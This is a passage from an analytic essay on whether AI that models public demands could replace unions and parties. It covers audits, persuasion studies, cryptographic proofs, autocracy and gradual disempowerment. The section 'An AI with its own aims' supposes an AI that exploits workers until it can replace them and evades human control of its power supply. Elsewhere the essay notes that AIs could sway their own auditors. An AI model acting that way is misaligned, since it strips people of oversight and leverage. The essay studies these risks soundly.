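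Marta can't check by herself whether the AI influenced her. If a conversation changes her mind, the new opinion is still hers, and she can't know what she would have thought without the conversation.

### What a random sample can miss

An independent auditor could interview 1,000 randomly chosen citizens and compare their answers with the AI's models. Suppose the AI has misread 50 of them, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is

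1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 points, so the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is a good estimate of how often the AI makes mistakes, but it says little about who suffers from them.

Suppose the country has 50 million people and 5,000 of them have kidney dialysis at home. Their machines use a lot of electricity, and the AI assumes that people who use a lot don't mind high prices. It therefore misreads all 5,000 patients in the same way. They are one in 10,000 people, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them (0.9999 to the power of 1,000).

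| Sample size | Margin of error around 5% | Chance of including no patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 points | 5% |

Even a sample of 30,000 would contain only about three home dialysis patients, who would hardly stand out among the roughly 1,500 people the AI had misread. The auditor could easily confirm the problem by interviewing 200 home dialysis patients, but she would need a reason to look at them. If she instead tested 10,000 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 would look misread even if the AI had read them all correctly.

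A kidney patients' association might notice sooner. A patient who finds that the AI has recorded her as a supporter of higher electricity prices may think it is an isolated mistake. If thirty members report the same mistake to the association in one month, its staff can see a pattern, and they may know enough about home dialysis to guess the cause.

Organizations have exposed faults in public systems before. In 2006 a Dutch group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed on television how to tamper with the type of machine that most Dutch voters used, and in 2008 the government decided to return to paper ballots. The group existed to challenge voting machines and didn't carry its members' other demands to the government, so its success is better evidence for independent watchdogs than for parties or unions.

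Some groups whose demands are misread will have no association, particularly if their members are poor or don't know one another. An AI complaints service could help them by finding similar complaints among all 50 million citizens. But if the AI that made the mistakes also ran the service, these groups would have to trust it to report its own failures.

### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

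An AI's mistakes can be hard to notice even when each person sees its answer and finds it reasonable. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found an example in the last week of campaigning for Japan's Lower House election. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven parties a voter should support. Their 36,300 fictional voters differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city, and most stated a view on one policy.

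The models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to tell voters to choose the Japanese Communist Party if those voters opposed amending the constitution than if they stated no view. A real voter might well have accepted this advice, since the Communists shared her view. But Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party shared it too, and she could not have learned from her own conversation that all five models favoured the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall could see this because they compared thousands of answers.

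The researchers attribute the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers block them, and models often classified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing which newspapers the models could access. They also used single messages from invented voters and didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's vote.

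The models' refusals were also uneven. GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party to 16.4% of voters with left-leaning views and 21.1% of those with right-leaning views. Among voters with the right-leaning view on foreign workers, it declined 37.9% of the time. If AI delegates abstained in this pattern, right-leaning voters would be undercounted, and people whose delegates did vote would have no reason to notice.

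A superintelligence would presumably recognize a party newspaper. It might still have blind spots of its own, which people might find harder to guess.

### Demands that the AI helped to create

An AI can change what people want by talking to them, even when they have only asked it for information. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 Americans about four policy proposals each. For each proposal, randomly chosen participants first spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that had strong views on the subject.

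People asked for information in about two thirds of their messages and for the chatbot's position in only 3.5%. Yet people who had used a chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer it favoured. Those who followed politics closely were no less susceptible. The comparison isn't perfect, because people with a chatbot typically took nearly four minutes to answer, while those without one took about 16 seconds. But extra time to think wouldn't obviously lead people towards the chatbot's view.

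A shift of that size can decide a close vote. Suppose 48% of residents want a tram line, and everyone first discusses it with an AI that favours the line. If support rises by five points to 53%, the AI would have created the majority it reported, even if it modelled every resident correctly, counted them all and applied majority rule as promised.

Chatbots that try to persuade people can have larger effects. Smithsonian Magazine describes experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters' ratings almost four points in her favour. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

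The most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released in June. It tested AI against ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

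When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that wanted to manufacture support for a tram line would need the effect to last only until it read people's preferences, so this decline would reassure only someone worried about permanent changes in public opinion.

An auditor could check for such influence by randomly choosing people whom the AI may not talk to about the tram, then comparing their opinions with everyone else's. With around 1,600 people in each group, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. She might underestimate the AI's influence, because people in the protected group could hear its arguments from friends. She would also need enough authority over the AI to stop it from talking to that group about the tram.

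### Mathematical proofs

Operators could publish proofs that their AI performed the calculation they announced. An operator would first publish a commitment to the model, which is a short code that fixes the model's contents without revealing them. It would then publish, with each result, a proof that this model produced that result. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method in which a verifier compares the commitment with the announced identity of the model, checks proofs for the separate layers of the calculation and accepts the result only if every check passes. Cryptographers call these zero-knowledge proofs because they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim being proved, so an operator could show that it had used citizens' data correctly without publishing the data.

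Such proofs are slow to generate for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token, or fragment of text, for the same model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months. The protocol proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but it replaces cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how models behave.

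Proof that an operator trained a model as it claimed could also help rule out some forms of secret political training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources such proofs would require for models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations.

It is much easier to prove that demands were counted correctly, since most aggregation rules need only simple arithmetic. Helios, an online voting system that Ben Adida introduced in 2008, lets voters confirm that their encrypted ballots are on a public list and lets anyone check the count. Mathematical proofs could similarly show that an AI applied its rule to everyone on a list, but not that the list is complete, that the models are accurate or that the AI didn't influence people's opinions. An operator could therefore prove that its AI calculated correctly even if the AI wrongly concluded that home dialysis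 patients want higher electricity prices.

People would still have to trust whoever maintains the list, along with the software and the experts who understand the proofs. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in a federal election because citizens must be able to check the essential steps without specialist knowledge. Even experts can have trouble with these systems. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which uses Helios for its elections, had to rerun an election because a trustee lost his part of the decryption key.

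Anyone with the right software could detect a false proof. Correcting the result would be up to the operator, or to a court or legislature with authority over the operator.

### Competing AI auditors

A second AI could examine the same evidence and report where it disagreed. If two auditors each miss 10% of serious errors, together they will miss only 1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when they always miss the same errors.

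The Japanese election study gives some reason to expect different AI models to fail in the same way. Models from three rival companies all directed left-leaning voters to the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall later tested four stronger models, including one from a fourth company, and found the same pattern. Hall expects parties to start writing web pages for AI to read, which could mislead every auditor that relied on them. Auditors would be more useful if they collected their own evidence, for example by interviewing citizens, instead of reading the same sources as the AI they were checking.

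A human judge would also have to decide which AI to believe when AIs disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them. In their experiments, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. A judge might therefore side with the AI that made more factual claims, whether or not they were true.

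One possible safeguard is to limit how fast and how much the AIs can write in a hearing. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. Such limits might not be enough against a superintelligence that could choose its few words much better than today's models do.

The public would have to trust that the auditors' developers weren't working together and that the governing AI gave the auditors complete records. A rival company would have a commercial reason to publicize a bad finding, and perhaps to exaggerate it. It couldn't order a correction, so it would need a regulator or enough angry customers to act on what it found.

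### Personal AI delegates

Marta's AI delegate could check her model every day, which she would probably never do herself. It could also compare results with other people's delegates. Under Immediate Acceptance, millions of delegates could quickly find the pairs of applicants whose letters revealed a mistake. If the delegates of thousands of dialysis patients found the same error in the patients' models, they could report it before anyone phoned an association.

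This would show that the AI's models conflicted with the delegates' reports, but not which were right. Hall's Free Systems essay reports that agents can change the values they express as they work, which he calls preference drift. In his experiments, agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. A delegate that had drifted might report errors in an accurate model of Marta.

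Hall also points out that users don't own their agents. If Marta asked her delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it, the company could change how the delegate behaves. He calls for technical guarantees that would make such interference detectable, backed by something like a lawyer's duty to a client. Without them, a delegate would be a poor check on a governing AI from the same company.

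If her delegate found an error, Marta could correct her own model. But someone would have to take up the whole group's case to correct the rule that misread every dialysis patient. The patients' delegates could do this together if the patients agreed to share their medical information and chose one delegate to speak for them. The patients would then have formed an association, like the tenants whom an AI introduced to one another.

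### A panel chosen by lottery

A panel of 100 randomly chosen citizens could question the AI's operator, inspect its records and order an independent experiment. Its members wouldn't owe their places to the AI or to a party, and nobody could lobby them before the draw. Once their names were known, though, an AI could try to persuade them, so they might need to be shielded from outside contact, as some juries are.

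A panel could show that ordinary people who had examined the evidence found it convincing. It would be unlikely to discover a problem like the dialysis patients' by itself, because the chance that any of its 100 members was a patient would be about 1%. Members would depend on witnesses to tell them where to look, and patients' associations would be obvious ones to call.

The public would have to trust whoever ran the lottery and chose the panel's expert advisers. If the panel found a problem, it could suspend the decision if the law gave it that power. Otherwise it could only publish a report. Most such panels disband after reporting, so somebody else would need to check a year later whether the AI had fixed the problem. A permanent office could do this, and it would be a human organization, though it would not convey anybody's demands.

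### Being verified and being believed

The public needs verification because the AI may be mistaken or dishonest. The AI needs people to believe it only if it depends on their cooperation, and it may be able to persuade them without verification. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An AI whose only aim was to be believed might find persuasion easier than an honest audit.

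Verification doesn't guarantee belief either. After the 2020 American presidential election, Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. In polls, most Republicans nationwide continued to doubt that Biden's victory was legitimate, and their party's leader was telling them it wasn't. If he had accepted the result, many of them might have too. A trusted party can therefore make it easier or much harder for a decision-maker to be believed.

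To give people good grounds for believing it, an honest AI would need an auditor that could reject it. Suppose people think the AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and an independent auditor approves 95% of honest AIs and 20% of dishonest ones. If the auditor approves this AI, they should put the chance that it is honest at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the AI could make the auditor approve anything, approval should leave their estimate at 50%.

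This gives an AI that depends on cooperation a reason to tolerate independent organizations, including some that will criticize it. A court or a foreign university might check the AI's reading of public demands as well as a union could, if people trusted it. An AI that did not need cooperation would have no such reason, and the people it governed would need verification most. An audit could show them that the AI had misread their demands, but they would also need some way to make it respond.

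## What organizations do besides carry information

In Premise 1 of the argument for direct modelling, organizations are a way for decision-makers to find out what people want. But decision-makers can know what people want and still not act on it.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes officials answer by posting a citizen's request for help in getting a minimum-income benefit on government web forums in 2,103 Chinese counties. Some counties, chosen at random, got only the request. In others, the writer also hinted at collective action, threatened to complain to higher officials, or claimed to be a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party. About a third of the counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, while claiming loyalty had no clear effect. Only the threat of collective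 action made officials more likely to reply publicly.

The need was the same in every version, so an official who only wanted to help poor people would have had the same reason to answer every request. A threat does carry some information, though, since it suggests that other people share the complaint. The researchers also measured replies, not whether anyone received the benefit.

### How refusals add up

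Leverage over a decision-maker usually depends on how many people act together. Suppose a factory's 1,000 workers each earn $200 a day and together produce goods worth $500,000 a day after the cost of materials. If one worker stays at home until her pay goes up, her colleagues can cover for her and the employer saves her wages. If all 1,000 stay at home, the employer saves $200,000 in wages but loses $500,000 of output, so the strike costs it $300,000 a day. A raise of $10 a day for everyone would cost only $10,000 a day, so a ten-day strike would cost the employer as much as 300 working days of the raise.

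Even if all the workers want a raise and the employer knows it, they may not strike, because each worker has to believe that enough others will join, like the protesters in Kuran's example. A union ballot shows them how many are willing, and a strike fund supports people who would otherwise run out of money in the second week. The union can also call the strike off, which is useful to the employer, who has little reason to pay for a settlement if half the workforce might stay out anyway.

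Parties can do something similar in a legislature. If a government has 52 of 100 seats and three of its members want more public housing, one of them can vote against the budget and it will still pass 51 to 49. If all three vote against it, it fails 49 to 51.

Movements organize people who don't share a workplace or legislature. Black passengers made up about three quarters of bus riders in Montgomery, Alabama, when they began to boycott the city's segregated buses in 1955. A new association ran a car pool of about 300 vehicles so people could still get to work, and the boycott lasted 381 days. The bus company lost most of its passengers, but segregation on the buses ended only after the federal courts ruled against it.

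If AI let machines produce a share *m* of the factory's output during a strike, the strike would cost the employer 500,000(1 − *m*) − 200,000 dollars a day.

| Output machines could produce during a strike | Daily cost to the employer | Working days of the raise that a ten-day strike would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | 300 |
| 30% | $150,000 | 150 |
| 50% | $50,000 | 50 |
| 60% | $0 | 0 |

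In this example the strikers lose their leverage while the employer still needs them for 40% of its output. Once their share falls below that, the employer would save money by doing without them and would probably dismiss them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose leverage this way as employers find AI alternatives to their members.

### What states have needed from their citizens

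Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from employers to whole societies. They argue that people influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because neither functions without them. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

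Some recent writing on AI and democracy adds that the period since industrialization may have been unusual. Factories brought many workers together in cities, where they could organize more easily and strikes did more damage. Governments came to rely on taxes from millions of people and on mass armies. Ordinary citizens therefore had more ways than most people before them to put pressure on employers and governments by refusing to cooperate.

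Belgium fits this account quite well. When its parliament rejected universal male suffrage in April 1893, the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within days, parliament gave all men over 25 a vote, though wealthier and better-educated men got up to three. A second general strike in 1902 failed to end the extra votes, and men got equal votes only after the First World War. But New Zealand also gave women the vote in 1893, after campaigners collected nearly 32,000 signatures without a general strike or a mass army behind them. So this kind of leverage can explain only part of why people gained political rights.

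If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. Several writers compare this with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of countries including Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, but this isn't true of Saudi Arabia. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of new spending, including on housing and wages. A government that doesn't need people's taxes may still pay to keep them quiet if it fears a revolt.

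That fear partly depends on whether soldiers and police would follow orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but an elite KGB unit refused to attack it, and the coup soon collapsed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a completely loyal force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. It suggests countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, since each country has more reason to worry about its adversaries' weapons than its own.

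All of this could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and governments that hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and because they would otherwise fall behind rivals that do. Elections might continue, but a government that needed little from its voters would lose less by ignoring them.

### An AI that serves a ruler

Autocrats seldom ignore associations, which suggests that associations do more than report what people want. If that were all they did, a ruler with a sufficiently good AI could ignore them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes how the Chinese Communist Party regulates and represses unions, organized religion and other groups. It also contrasts Egypt, whose rulers had repressed or co-opted civil society before the 2011 uprisings, with Tunisia, where an independent trade union federation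 pressed the new government to become democratic. The two countries differed in other ways, including the political power of their armies, and the federation couldn't make democracy last. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and took most power for himself.

Chinese censorship suggests that an autocrat might fear collective action more than criticism. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them. Censors were no more likely to remove even vitriolic criticism of leaders and policies than other posts. They concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together, whatever the subject. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, for example, posts about him surged and so did censorship,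 according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in the sample coincided with campaigns in which the government had asked for criticism of its proposals. Censors might be less tolerant of unsolicited criticism, so Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend a more cautious version of the claim. But a government that solicits complaints while stopping people from organizing around them uses the public's information without giving the public any leverage.

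A ruler who understands individuals better may also treat them worse. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that dictators who can't identify their determined opponents have to buy off discontented people in general. For instance, a ruler might face 10,000 discontented people, 20 of whom would organize a protest. He could spend $1 million to give everyone a benefit worth $100, which would leave the organizers with few followers. Or he could try to arrest the organizers, at $10,000 per arrest. If only one arrest in ten catches an organizer, he needs about 200 arrests, which cost $2 million, so the benefit is cheaper. If better surveillance makes half the arrests accurate, he needs only about 40, which cost $400,000, and he can save money by cancelling the benefit.

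Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance programme that Chinese counties completed at different times. After the first phase, counties with finished systems spent about 4% to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere, but education spending showed no clear difference. Street cameras installed in a later phase were associated with roughly one extra political prisoner a year for every ten counties, where the average had been 1.3. The gap in prisoners had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because the dissidents had learned to hide. Xu's theory applies to stable dictatorships that don't depend on resource revenues.

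A ruler who can use a model to learn that a woman wants better pensions might also learn from it that she is likely to organize a march for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes direct modelling will make governments more responsive.

AI can also reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts. Local security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and those that bought more of it later hired fewer police. The researchers couldn't directly measure whether the technology prevented protests (MIT News, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*), so they looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. They found that it led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

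A ruler may keep some organizations going. China's official trade union federation has around 300 million members, but the Communist Party controls it, and workers can't use it to organize a strike the party opposes. Independent groups can still be useful to people under such governments. *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (Kerley 2025) describes groups that help people get around internet censorship, use AI to search public documents for signs of corruption, and investigate governments' purchases of surveillance technology. Kerley works for an American foundation that funds civil society groups, so she has reason to think well of them, and her examples don't show that such groups could resist a superintelligence.

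### An AI with its own aims

An AI that pursued its own aims would find some organizations useful while it still depended on human workers. It might prefer to deal with one union leader who can promise that 10,000 power workers will show up, rather than try to keep each worker content. It wouldn't need the union to tell it what the workers wanted, and it would satisfy their demands only as far as it had to.

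The AI would also have to pay the workers only until it could replace them. If it expects to do that within five years, it can offer them very high wages for five years and then stop paying. The workers would do better to ask for something the AI couldn't later take back, such as permanent control over its power supply. But the AI might refuse, or find a way around that control once it no longer needed them.

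People might come to depend on the AI faster than it stopped depending on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch off a system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no other way to run its hospitals or communications. A strike against such a system might hurt the strikers most. The paper suggests asking whether people could in practice take back the work they have delegated. They would need fallback systems, staff who still knew how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures. A nurses' association could help by insisting that wards work without the AI one day a month, even if patients waited longer that day.

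Once machines did all the necessary work and could defend themselves, the AI would need neither the organizations nor the demands.

### Organizing people whom nobody needs

Organizations combine the leverage their members already have. A union whose members do work that nobody needs has no leverage to combine, so even a perfectly disciplined strike would put no pressure on anyone. If AI takes away people's leverage, it seems to follow that organizations can't preserve it.

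But people are unlikely to lose their leverage all at once. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Leverage might follow a similar path. If machines did 90% of the factory's work but nothing could leave the building without 20 crane operators, those 20 could stop production by themselves. They might use that power to get themselves very high wages or, if they belonged to the same union as the other 980 workers, to bargain for everyone.

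Swedish unions have tried sympathy strikes against Tesla. After about 130 mechanics went on strike in October 2023 to get a collective agreement, dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars and postal workers stopped delivering its licence plates. Two years later Tesla still hadn't signed. Workers with more leverage can use it to help workers with less, but a determined employer may hold out anyway.

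Consumers have some leverage too. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* recommends boycotts of technology companies that help governments suppress people, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists refusal to adopt AI among the ways people can limit its power. Both work best while people have money to spend and can manage without the product. Most households get their money from wages, so without redistribution they would lose much of their influence as customers when they lost their jobs.

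The better reply to the objection is that organizations could use their members' leverage, while they have it, to secure things that last longer, such as laws. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations, sees less urgency. It expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so it treats much of their loss of influence as a problem politics can deal with.

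Retired people give some support to this view. They can't strike, but elected governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. Norway's history also gives it some support. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one after oil made the government rich. But Norway still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An election also removes a government only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. If AI replaced those people, the retired would be relying on the AI, or on whoever controlled it, to respect the election.

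Organizations can also win contracts that protect their members. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and later secured limits on port automation. They may have less bargaining power when their contract expires in 2030.

Ownership would give people an income that didn't depend on work. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests cooperatives and similar companies as ways to share AI's benefits more widely. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on payments from the state lose their economic leverage over it, while it gains leverage over them. Owning the assets directly might be safer,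 but it isn't enough by itself. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

That leaves control of the AI itself. A law could divide the cryptographic key needed to change a government AI's instructions among seven bodies, including parliament, the courts, opposition parties and unions, and require any four to agree. People would then have leverage that didn't depend on their work, because their representatives could refuse to approve a change. But if Michels was right about leaders, an ambitious president might need to win over only the leaders of four bodies. The arrangement also assumes that engineers know how to make a superintelligence obey the instructions the key protects, and the key might be useless if the AI has its own aims.

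Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because they cost money and put countries that adopt them at a disadvantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The timing is also awkward, because workers would have to demand these protections while their wages were rising and the danger still looked remote. According to the reply, then, organizations have an important job before superintelligence arrives or in its first years, but the reply doesn't show that they would succeed.

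### An AI that serves the public

If people did secure an AI that wanted to serve them, they wouldn't have to force it to take their side, but they might still have to convince it that their complaints were serious. It could misread a group, as it misread the home dialysis patients, and be too confident in its model to believe them. A strike is harder to dismiss than a complaint because people who give up three weeks' wages are unlikely to be exaggerating how much they care.

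But leverage is a poor guide to need. Dockworkers can stop a country's trade, whereas people who look after disabled relatives at home can hardly stop work at all. An AI that gave the most to whoever could cause the most disruption would serve the public badly, as would a government that listened only to the groups Olson expected to organize. An AI might be right to refuse some strikers' demands.

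A fairer arrangement would give everyone the same power to interrupt the AI. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a national vote on a new law by signing a petition within 100 days. Carers could use a rule like that as easily as dockworkers, although it would be odd for them to rely on the AI to lead a campaign against its own decision.

Even if such an AI had no need of parties or unions, people might still need them, because their aims and abilities differ from the AI's. A landlord who already knows about every broken boiler doesn't need a tenants' association to tell him, but his tenants may need one to get the boilers repaired. If he repairs them promptly, they need the association less, though they may still want to stay organized in case he sells the building.

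The same is true of an AI that serves the public today. Its developer might replace it, a new government might change its instructions, or it might never have had the aims people believed it had. An organization that can respond quickly takes a long time to build. The groups in ISAIAH, for example, had been negotiating for years before their disagreement over abortion. People who wait until they need leverage may be unable to organize in time, particularly if the AI can detect their efforts.

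Keeping an organization together in the meantime would be difficult. Few people will pay dues and attend meetings for decades to guard against something that may never happen, especially if the AI is governing well. Organizations that people join for other reasons, such as churches, sports clubs and mutual insurance societies, might be the most likely to last.
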